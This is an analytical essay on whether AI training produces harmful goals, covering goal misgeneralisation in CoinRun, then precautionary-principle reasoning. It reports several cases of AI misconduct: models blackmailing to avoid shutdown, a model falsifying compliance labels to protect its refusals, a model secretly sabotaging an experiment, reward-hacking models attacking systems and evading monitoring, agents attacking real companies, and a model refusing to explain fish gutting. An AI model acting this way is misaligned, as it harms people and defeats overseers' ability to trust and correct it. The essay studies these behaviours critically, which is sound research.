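Belrose and Pope also question whether networks have goals that can be counted. People who discuss scheming often picture a model as having a general engine for getting things done and a separate slot that holds its goal, so that changing the slot's contents would direct the same engine to a new purpose. Whether models have such a slot matters because Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. If the slot explained everything a model did, we might be entitled to consider its possible contents equally likely.

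Belrose and Pope think that a network learns many habits, each of which responds to particular circumstances, and that people may then find it convenient to describe the overall pattern as a goal. They call the view that goals are basic "goal realism" and their own view "goal reductionism". They expect reductionism to be true of AI systems mainly because a separate slot for a goal would use a lot of resources. A chess program that could switch at any moment to losing on purpose, or to arranging its pieces in pretty patterns, would have to carry knowledge that never helped it win. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for its task than by assembling it from general-purpose parts.

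Belrose and Pope add that even an explicit inner objective need not determine what a system does. In one example, a hospital planner uses a language model to propose many plans for an operation and a second network to score each plan for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit. The planner then picks the plan with the lowest score. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. Belrose and Pope would not expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery, because nothing in past medical records would train the scoring network to give such a plan an extreme score.

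The example shows that searching harder for a high score does not automatically produce a schemer, though a hospital that only cleaned would still serve its patients badly. The example is less reassuring about systems that use a detailed model of the world to predict the consequences of their plans, because they could discover that blackmail works without having seen it in the records.

Belrose and Pope find the same mistake in the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument against natural selection. Fodor noted that a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at small black dots will catch the same meals wherever the dots are flies, so selection cannot favor one over the other. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no exact fact about which of the two the frog wants. Selection only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and for all practical purposes such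 a frog is aiming at the right thing.

Reductionism about goals is sensible for frogs in an ordinary pond. But if someone fills the pond with floating black pellets, how the frog behaves matters a great deal, whether or not we describe the difference as one of goals. Goal misgeneralisation concerns such changes in environment. Reductionism turns the worry about hidden goals into a worry about behaviour in new situations, which is easier to study but may be just as serious.

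Carlsmith replied with the example of someone who buys a ticket to New York because she wants to go there. She has the destination in mind and understands how the ticket will help her reach it. Her goal helps explain what she does, even if nobody could find a slot for it in her brain. Belrose and Pope did not mean to deny that some AI systems will have goals in this sense. The dispute therefore matters more for whether we can treat goals as equally likely outcomes of a random draw than for whether a model could scheme, since people sometimes scheme and their brains are presumably no more neatly organized than a neural network.

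### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known test of how training selects between goals is the coin experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only way to score. A program keeps generating new levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

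In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the experimenters then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the enemies skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It missed slightly fewer coins than an agent that could not see them would have, so the coin may have had a little influence. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical scores in training, and the agent had mostly learned to go right.

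The experimenters then trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in only 2% of levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin, and doing it in more levels helped further. With 2% of the coins elsewhere, an agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 0.2 points out of 10 per level on average, so a small difference in score was enough to change what the agent pursued. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level, and found that the agent then went after coins anywhere in the level.

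Critics of counting arguments find this encouraging. Of the rules that fit the 2% of levels with moved coins, a vast number would make the agent do something absurd when the coin was somewhere new, but the agent learned none of them. Even its original mistake was simple, and a person could have guessed it from looking at the levels.

People who worry about goal risk point out that the agent learned to pursue a stand-in for the intended goal even though the reward was exactly what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues note that almost every real problem contains such stand-ins, and the correction worked because the experimenters already knew which two goals to separate.

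Their other experiments show that a little variety in training is not always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In one, a mouse was trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When the experimenters let the cheese appear anywhere within a small region around the corner, the mouse went on relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Colour and shape had fitted the training equally well, so the preference for colour came from the network's inductive bias, which counting the two options would not have revealed.

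Another agent earned points for opening chests, which each needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons on the screen that showed what it was carrying. Keys turned up more often than rewards, which may have made them easier to learn to pursue. This is a small example of a means becoming an end, and a reason to expect unintended goals to be closely related to the intended one.

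CoinRun also bears on the dispute about separate goals. The agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose its moves and a *critic* that estimated during training how much reward was coming. The critic gave the highest value to being at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to its estimates. If the actor had shared that goal, it would have stayed at the wall. But when the experimenters made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, while the designers had wanted the agent to get the coin. This fits a bundle of habits better than a single, separate goal, although the two parts had different jobs, which gave them some reason to differ.

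Byrnes accepts that the CoinRun agents behaved as the critics say but denies that this tells us much about scheming. Moving the coins worked because an agent with the wrong goal lost points. A CoinRun agent did not know it was in training and could not have collected coins in order to get something else later. A capable schemer could do this, so varying the levels would not distinguish it from a model that wanted coins. But Byrnes is not sure that scheming is a good way to think about today's language models, and he agrees that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if we have other reasons to set scheming aside.

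The order in which a model learns things may therefore matter a great deal. Carlsmith notes that until a model understands its situation, training penalises a schemer-like goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward. Developers could use that period to train the model in varied situations, as the experimenters did with the coins, so that it acquires the intended goal before it can fake one. The period may be short for a language model, which can learn what AI training is from the text it reads before anyone starts to reward its behaviour.

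## What the behaviour of trained models adds

In 2023 there was little direct evidence about the goals of AI systems. For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) surveyed what there was and interviewed six researchers who worked on the risk, but no sceptics.

Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system exploits a badly specified objective. An agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to go round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more than finishing the race. A program used in health care estimated how sick patients were by predicting what their care would cost. It rated Black patients as less sick than they were, because the health system spent less on them.

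The few examples of goal misgeneralisation all came from demonstrations such as CoinRun. Researchers could observe only the agents' behaviour, so it was unclear whether the agents had goals at all. The theoretical arguments for power-seeking seemed strong to Hadshar, but she knew of no convincing case in a real system. Some language models produced text expressing a desire for more power, though they may just have been repeating the kind of text they were trained on. She called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive" and suggested that the systems of the time might not have been goal-directed enough to show the problem.

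Models now work as agents for hours at a time, so there is much more behaviour to examine. When one of them does something harmful, there are at least four possible explanations:

- Training gave it goals unlike any human's, which usually coincide with what people want.
- It copied a motive from human writing, which is full of schemers and villains.
- It pursued its assigned task too hard and ignored limits that a careful person would respect.
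- It treated a test as a story and played the part that the story seemed to call for.

The explanations overlap, since a model could learn its role from a novel. But they differ on what should make the behaviour more or less common.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies acted as agents inside fictional organisations. In the best-known test, the model learned that it was about to be shut down and found emails showing that an employee was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless they were kept running.

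Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's own Claude 4 models had done this. They concluded that the cause was mostly a gap in later training, which had probably not rewarded anything like blackmail. Nearly all the safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to act with, so in this situation the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which probably included a lot of science fiction about badly behaved machines.

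Two of their results support this. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers also trained a model on invented stories about AI systems that behave admirably, along with documents describing the character they wanted Claude to have. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

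If the model had a settled wish to survive, a change of name should make little difference. Both results are consistent with the model playing a role it learned from human writing. They do not prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. The instructions matter too. *From 8B to Frontier*, a forum post about rerunning the test on 22 models, reports that permissive instructions raised one small model's blackmail rate from 18% to 68%, as its earlier experiments had found.

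Kutasov and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy of training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations. The average rate of misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a *user* facing a dilemma, worked at least as well.

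This is encouraging, because the lesson carried over to a situation quite unlike the training. But a model can also score well because training fixed its behaviour only in situations like the tests. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on dilemmas like those in the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved more often than later models did.

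### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Excitement about this research faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and analysed the results statistically. He found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it, and that Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

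Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute find similar faults in the research on scheming, much of which relies on anecdotes. In one popular story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing for the model.

Many studies also lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. This shows that models can follow an instruction to underperform, which is much less worrying than underperforming without one. Similarly, a model told both to finish its work at all costs and to shut down may follow either instruction. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might be just as inconsistent, and nobody would find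 that alarming.

They criticise the blackmail test for blocking other ways for the model to reach its goal and putting it under strong pressure. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. They compare a model to an actor, who may play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence.

They are right about frequency. The comparison with an actor is less reassuring, because an AI agent playing a blackmailer may have a working email account and could send real threats. Summerfield and colleagues want experiments that could distinguish scheming from more mundane explanations. They do not claim that scheming is unlikely in future systems.

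Some later work comes closer to that standard. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models 18 records in which another model had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether that model had followed its instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers changed only what they told the judging models about how they would use the label.

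When told that "non-compliant" records would serve as examples of what future models should *not* do, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. It was wrong 17% of the time when told this about "compliant" records instead, and 28% of the time when no consequence was stated. The model often made its motive plain in its written reasoning, where it objected to training future models not to make a refusal that it considered right.

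Under a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's errors fell to 7%, but the model mostly declined to give a valid label, which is a legitimate way to object. Models from other companies made far fewer errors in the original version. However, the researchers chose records about topics Claude models tend to care about, so the experiment cannot be used to rank the companies.

This is better evidence of a goal beyond the assigned task than the blackmail test, because the model changed its answer when the consequences changed. The goal was also recognisably human, since a clerk might misfile a form to protect someone from a punishment she thinks unjust. Anthropic trains its models to have ethical commitments, so what the model valued is less surprising than its willingness to falsify a label for it.

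In another of their tests, models ran an experiment at a fictional AI laboratory after objecting to it on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, though many did so openly. But Gemini said in 12 runs that the situation might be a test, and Lynch and colleagues had looked for scenarios that would produce failures. The result shows that a model can sabotage work it objects to, but gives little idea of how often this would happen outside a test.

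### Faulty code and fictional villains

A different line of research began in 2025, when Betley and colleagues reported that language models they had trained to write code with security flaws began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, with some declaring themselves Nazis. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers an explanation based on "features", patterns of activity inside a network that correspond roughly to particular concepts. One feature represents a toxic character, and bad training examples in many fields strengthen it. Researchers can make a model behave worse by turning this feature up and better by turning it down. Training on a small amount of harmless data also reversed the damage, even when the data had nothing to do with ethics.

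Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such features in four models with public weights. By strengthening a single feature, they made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that had this effect, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that researchers can identify the relevant persona in a model before it is trained to misbehave, so the bad training seems to bring out something already there.

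Copying from human text fits these results best of the four explanations. If training had given the models goals unlike any human's, it would be odd for training on bad code to make them act like a familiar kind of villain. However, the change spreads in a much less human way, as the essay on selective breeding noted.

In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the finding is mildly good news. If bad traits come as a bundle, good ones may too, and developers could improve many kinds of behaviour by training a few. But they doubt that what a model represents as "good" would still be good if a superintelligence pursued it to the limit. One older model, for example, refused to explain how to gut a fish because it considered this unethical. They also repeat that a model can understand a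 concept without caring about it.

The fish example shows that a model's idea of good conduct can be wrong in unusual cases. It is weaker evidence about what a much more capable model would learn, because the mistake was crude and developers have an obvious reason to correct it. The point about motivation is harder to dismiss, because the same experiments show how easily a little training can replace a model's character with a different one.

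### Training that rewards cheating

A model can also learn bad habits because training rewards them. In reinforcement learning, it may find a way to get a high score without doing its task properly. This is called reward hacking, and the boat that went in circles was an earlier example. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares reward hacking with CoinRun, where an agent also did the right thing in training for the wrong reason.

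Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, tested how far such habits spread. They trained a large model from Anthropic's Opus class on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. The trained model did much worse things than cheat in simulations, where it attacked outside computer systems to steal the answers to its task, tampered with its own scoring and tried to get round safety monitoring. The original model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

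The model's written reasoning focused heavily on getting a high score. When there was no obvious grader and no reward for misbehaving, the model appeared well behaved. The researchers found no sign that it tried to protect itself or to gain reward beyond its current task.

This matches the explanation of over-zealous pursuit, although the model seemed to pursue the score more than the task itself. The comparison with evolution also looks less apt, because the agent ended up with a goal very close to what its training had measured. The damage came from the gap between the score and what the developers wanted, and did not require inner misalignment.

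Qi and colleagues deliberately used faulty tasks, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces this result. They consider the experiment a plausible picture of what would happen if a developer made little effort to prevent cheating. More worryingly, they found it very hard to tell from ordinary safety tests that anything was wrong with the model.

### Models that entered real systems

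In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained access to real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left them connected to the internet. They worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours per run.

Anthropic at first described the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were simulated. On closer study, it concluded that the models had reasoned with bias and acted recklessly. The models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real when accepting it would have meant giving up the task.

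The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers reran the model from points in the record, with clearer signs that the situation was real. It acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but generally continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model recognised that its target was a real company and assumed, without checking, that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A third model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but carried on in most reruns.

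Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide what the models had done. The company was judging its own products, and it has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to investigate. When questioned afterwards, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm if researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer, which complicates the finding that the models did not try to hide their actions.

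Over-zealous pursuit of the task explains these incidents best. Like the robot that disables its off switch to deliver coffee, the models caused trouble by pursuing an ordinary goal and giving too little weight to everything else. A model with strange goals of its own might have used its hours on the open internet for something other than the task, but none of these models did.

Role-play is also part of the explanation, because the models had been told that everything was a simulation. But this weakens the role-play defence of earlier experiments. Even if a model behaves badly only when it thinks a situation is fictional, that behaviour still matters if the model cannot reliably tell fiction from reality, or has a motive to misjudge which it is in. Anthropic notes that much of its training takes place in simulated environments, which may have made models too ready to assume that they are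 in one.

Anthropic later built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it on several models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret because the program running the test tried to provoke misconduct, and the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

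The company also found that leaving out some training tasks had probably contributed to the biased reasoning. These tasks were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model for giving up. The company left them out of the final version of Mythos 5 partly because they seemed to make the model lazier and partly because employees found the version without them more useful. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training showed less biased reasoning. Developers can therefore influence the fault, but they may also overlook it or accept it for the sake of a more convenient product.

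### Alien drives or human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares read the behaviour of present models very differently. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they argue that models have strange drives that only mostly coincide with helpfulness. They offer six kinds of evidence:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and blackmailed in tests.
- In a fictional scenario, nine of ten models were willing to let a person die to avoid being replaced.
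- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks. One user said that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in a less obvious place.
- The chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots encouraged some users' delusions, and in some cases suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that everything on the list is distinctly human. People blackmail, cheat, flatter and encourage each other's delusions, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people, and that the list is therefore better evidence for "human drives" than for alien ones.

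Barnett and colleagues have the stronger case on the content of the behaviour. The research on villainous personas traces some of it to human stories, and the blackmail rate fell when developers supplied better stories. A theory based on the human-written text that models learn from also gives a specific reason to expect flattery and antisemitism. The theory of alien drives predicts that models will sometimes do things nobody intended, but not these behaviours in particular.

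Yudkowsky and Soares also mention behaviour that is harder to call human. Two models left to talk to each other can drift into gibberish. In the video game Minecraft, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled other players into a small box to protect them. Odd-looking strings of text can make a model abandon its rules. Barnett and colleagues answer that such strings are weak evidence about future systems, which may not be surrounded by people trying to trick them. This dismisses the evidence too quickly, because many people try to trick the systems in use today. Still, a model can fail in strange ways when confused without having a strange goal.

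The most interesting example is that ChatGPT has encouraged psychotic people's delusions in long conversations, even though it will explain, if asked, that nobody should do this. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as early evidence that a system can know what is right without acting on it. It does show that, but people also fail to act on what they know, as doctors who smoke do. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the model may in some sense lose track of what it knows after hours of conversation. A simpler possible explanation is that training rewarded replies that users liked, and users usually like agreement.

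Human-like drives could still be dangerous. Some powerful people have done catastrophic harm to others, and a widely used model can have millions of conversations at once, so a flaw that would be limited to one person in a human could appear in all of them. Barnett and colleagues argue that people who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept AI systems that are morally similar to humans. But Vetter and colleagues found that one internal feature could turn a well-behaved model into a badly behaved one. Human character rarely changes so easily, so a system can draw its motives from human writing and still hold them much less firmly than people do.

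### From present models to more capable ones

Millions of people use AI models every day in situations the models were not trained on, and Barnett and colleagues point out that we rarely if ever catch one plotting against humanity. They think this is direct evidence against the claim that training produces alien goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a model's friendly behaviour weak evidence of kindness, because developers train models to seem friendly. They say an AI trained to play a kind assistant need not be kind, just as an AI told to play a sea captain does not become one. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they add that a system that acts nicely 95% of the time may not be 95% nice.

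Summerfield and colleagues use the idea of role-play to discount bad behaviour, and Yudkowsky and Soares use it to discount good behaviour. Anyone who accepts the idea has to apply it to both. If a blackmail threat in a contrived scenario is weak evidence of what a model wants, a kind answer to a routine question may be weak evidence too. How a model behaves in unfamiliar situations where something is at stake is better evidence in both cases.

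Good behaviour is weaker evidence of good goals if a model could hide bad ones. Suppose a model with good goals behaves well in 99% of tests, and a model with bad goals that it cannot hide behaves well in 80%. Someone who starts at even odds and sees a model behave well in ten independent tests should become about 89% confident that its goals are good. But if a model with bad goals can recognise the tests and also behaves well in 99% of them, the same ten results should leave the odds unchanged.

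Early language models were probably poor at sustained deception, so their good behaviour was fairly informative about them. That behaviour counts against the idea that training gives a model something close to a random goal. The same behaviour from a much more capable model would be less informative, unless researchers could also examine its internal workings or be sure it did not know it was being tested. This is one reason the two sides can draw different conclusions about future models from the same chatbot's friendly behaviour.

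They also disagree about how AI will become dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the period before an AI can defeat humanity from the period after, and argue that any method developers test in the first must work immediately in the second. Barnett and colleagues expect a gradual transition. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world either. They expect people to notice and correct problems while AI systems are in that middle range, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Kraus also finds that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain why they expect such a sharp division, though he suggests they may have in mind the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans.

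The evidence from 2026 gives some support to each side. Anthropic's newer models reason in a less biased way than its older ones, and much of the improvement came before anyone was measuring the problem. But progress was uneven. In the simulated exercise, the rate of severely harmful actions was 22% for Claude Opus 4.7, 39% for Opus 4.8 and 82% for Mythos 5 before it fell again. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave. Gradual progress gives developers time to correct faults, but that helps much less when they haven't found them.

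Carlsmith takes a position between the two sides. He thinks AI systems with alien motives might still be reliable enough outside their training, and he is more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky and Soares. But he thinks it is extremely dangerous to depend on such systems to turn down opportunities for power once they are more intelligent than people. If developers have to do so for a while, he wants them to move quickly to something safer.

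## Precautionary arguments, and how much evidence they still need

We cannot work out the probability of an AI catastrophe from human evolution or the range of possible goals, and tests of present models are consistent with very different estimates. Someone can accept this and still want governments to act, much as people buy fire insurance without working out the probability of a fire. This attitude is usually called the precautionary principle. Since the 1980s, governments have written it into many environmental agreements, and philosophers and lawyers have argued about what it means.

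### The parts of the principle

*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) reports that in 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the principle. The damage condition describes the harm. The knowledge condition sets out how much people must know about the connection between an activity and that harm. The remedy is what they should then do, which could range from banning the activity to paying for research into alternatives.

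Changing any part of a precautionary principle produces a different principle. Under one version, if some scientific evidence suggests that a type of AI system could kill millions of people, its developer must report every test result. Under another, if such a disaster is possible at all, nobody may build the system. A person could accept the reporting rule and reject the ban.

In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out one excuse for inaction but does not oblige anyone to act. Turner and Hartzell point out that a company that takes no precautions still complies, as long as it does not give scientific uncertainty as its reason.

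The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers weak versions of the precautionary principle trivial because everyone already accepts them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* disagrees because regulators have often waited for proof. By the time scientists had established that asbestos caused lung disease, for example, it was often too late to prevent severe harm. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists agreed on a stronger version, the Wingspread Statement. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established the causes.

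### Choosing by the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner bases his version on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The table below gives invented values for two options under two ways that advanced AI might turn out, with higher values being better.

| | Advanced AI would be safe | Advanced AI would be disastrous |
|---|---|---|
| Build it now | 100 | −900 |
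| Wait for better safeguards | 80 | 80 |

Maximin favours waiting, because the worst outcome of waiting is 80 and the worst outcome of building now is −900. The usual alternative is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the probability of disaster is *p*, then

expected value of building now = 100(1 − *p*) − 900*p* = 100 − 1,000*p*

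Waiting is worth 80 in either case, so it has the higher expected value only if *p* is more than 2%. If *p* is 1%, building now has an expected value of 90, so someone who went by expected value would build. Someone who followed maximin would wait even if *p* were one in a trillion.

That seems excessive, and Gardiner does not recommend maximin for every decision. He applies it only when four conditions hold:

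- Nobody has reliable information about the probabilities.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

His everyday example is buying insurance. It is less clear that AI meets the second condition, since many people hope that advanced AI will cure diseases that would go on killing people during a delay. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel objects more broadly that Gardiner's conditions pick out easy decisions, in which many different rules agree. Critics can then reply that no special principle is needed to recommend a measure that requires little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe.

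An expected-value calculation can also give a clear answer without a precise probability. In the example, someone who thinks the probability of disaster is between 5% and 30% should wait, because the whole range is above the 2% threshold. The answer is unclear only if the range includes 2%, as a range from 0.1% to 10% does. In that case, a separate precautionary rule could make a difference. Some defenders of precaution would plan for the top of the range, provided that the whole range is realistic.

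### When caution is also dangerous

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that a strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating such risks forbids every option. Sunstein thinks the rule seems useful only because people concentrate on one danger and overlook the others. He attributes this partly to their fearing losses more than they value gains, and partly to their mistaken belief that nature is benign.

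The problem appears if we add a third column to the table, representing a pandemic that only advanced AI could stop. If waiting is worth −900 in that column, both options have a worst outcome of −900, so maximin ranks them equally.

The usual reply is that most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe harms, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read gives the example of a person who never goes out for fear of traffic. Staying in is not cautious, because a life without exercise has its own dangers, so people have to judge what is cautious on balance.

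Steel points out that demanding evidence of a harm does not remove the contradiction, because there may be equally good evidence that the remedy would be harmful. He thinks a better answer is to require that remedies be proportionate, meaning both consistent and efficient. A remedy is consistent if the version of the principle that supports it does not also count against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the consistent remedies.

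Suppose our version of the precautionary principle requires action whenever there is some scientific evidence of a threat to millions of lives. It might support a worldwide ban on advanced AI, but it would also count against the ban if enforcing it created a credible threat of war between nuclear powers. A rule that developers must maintain a tested way of shutting their models down would satisfy the principle much more easily.

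The philosopher Martin Peterson argues that every serious version of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions of rational choice. Critics reply that his proof assumes people can list every outcome and compare their likelihoods, which they cannot do in the cases that call for precaution. However, *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends his results to cases where probabilities are very unclear or outcomes are hard to compare. This makes it harder to defend precaution as a complete rule for choosing between options. The objection has less force against the Rio version, because that version only rules out a bad argument for delay.

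### Why a bare possibility is not enough

Manson also considered a version in which the mere possibility of catastrophic harm is enough to require a remedy. Turner and Hartzell compare this with Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. For all anyone knows, there may instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest, and a precaution may likewise lead to a worse catastrophe than the one it was meant to prevent.

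Expected value has a similar problem with tiny probabilities. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), an unarmed mugger tries to persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising to repay him with a large sum of money. Pascal replies that he doubts the man has that much. Larger promises are less believable, so they do not make the deal any better.

The mugger then claims to have magical powers. In the version retold in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), he offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life for his wallet. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the man is telling the truth, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days on average, which is much more than the wallet is worth. If Pascal thinks the chance is smaller, the mugger can promise more days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

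Most people think Pascal has made a mistake, but it is hard to say what it is. In Russell's sequel, a friend advises Pascal to allow for errors in his estimates of expected value. Another response is that keeping the wallet might also have a minute chance of bringing an enormous reward. The problem can arise without magic, too. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

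An argument for action on AI resembles Pascal's mugging if it relies on the size of the disaster to make up for a negligible probability. People who put the probability at several per cent are not making that argument. Their estimate may be wrong, but we routinely take precautions against risks with that probability.

Defenders of precaution avoid these traps by requiring the threat to be realistic. Read goes further than most in rejecting the demand for "evidence-based" policy, and would avoid new forms of pollution even without any evidence that they do harm. Yet when he argues for strong action on the climate, he too appeals to scientific grounds for thinking that disaster is a real possibility and not merely a logical one. Other writers accept weaker evidence when the harm would be greater, but only if the threat is realistic. Some people believe that 5G mobile networks will ruin the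 health of millions, but no credible science supports them, so the precautionary principle does not apply.

The threshold for evidence can also be too high. Turner and Hartzell note that if counting something as a threat requires solid evidence, the precautionary principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. David Resnik, another philosopher, looks for scientific reasons to find a threat plausible, which can include analogies, precedents and how well the hypothesis explains what we already know. He insists that plausibility is different from probability.

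### Whether the two arguments about goals clear the bar

The human case is stronger by Resnik's standard than as a basis for estimating a probability. It is a precedent for one step towards disaster, since it shows that an optimisation process can produce a very capable agent with goals of its own. Natural selection and AI training differ too much for us to infer how often this will happen in AI. But a single precedent can be enough to show that something is a realistic possibility, especially if we also roughly understand how it could happen again.

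The precedent of human evolution doesn't cover the later steps in the argument for AI goal risk. When people began to care about things other than genetic fitness, no designer lost control of them, because natural selection is not an agent. The human case is therefore a reason to take unintended goals seriously, but it provides little evidence about whether developers would fail to notice and correct them.

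The random-goal argument is weaker. By itself, it shows only that harmful goals are logically possible, and perhaps that most possible goals are harmful under many ways of counting them. That is not enough to justify precautions. Most liquids that could fill a bottle would be bad to drink, but that is no reason to take precautions with a bottle from a factory that handles only spring water. We would need some reason to think the factory might fill it with something else.

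Evidence from trained models provides better support than either argument. Agents have learned to pursue a stand-in for the intended goal, a model trained on faulty tasks attacked other systems in simulations to raise its score, and models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026. These cases make it realistic that developers will build capable systems that do seriously harmful things nobody wanted. The claim that this would lead to a permanent loss of human control still depends mostly on theory, but unlike the case against 5G, that theory includes a stated mechanism.

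### A warning without a probability

In 2020 two AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, debated whether a case for concern needs a probability. Shah defended an argument from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Designers had built almost every AI system so far to optimise a specification they fixed in advance. A superintelligent agent built this way would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. So people who want superintelligent AI without these problems will have to change how they build AI.

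Shah said this did not show how likely a disaster was, since people might change their methods anyway. He thought it still established that somebody had to do the work.

Ngo objected that designers give the specification to the training process, not to the trained system, and that whether training produces harmful goals depends on the details in a complicated way. Shah answered that a perfect optimiser with a fixed specification would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe. He wanted a better argument for safety than the fact that our optimisers are imperfect.

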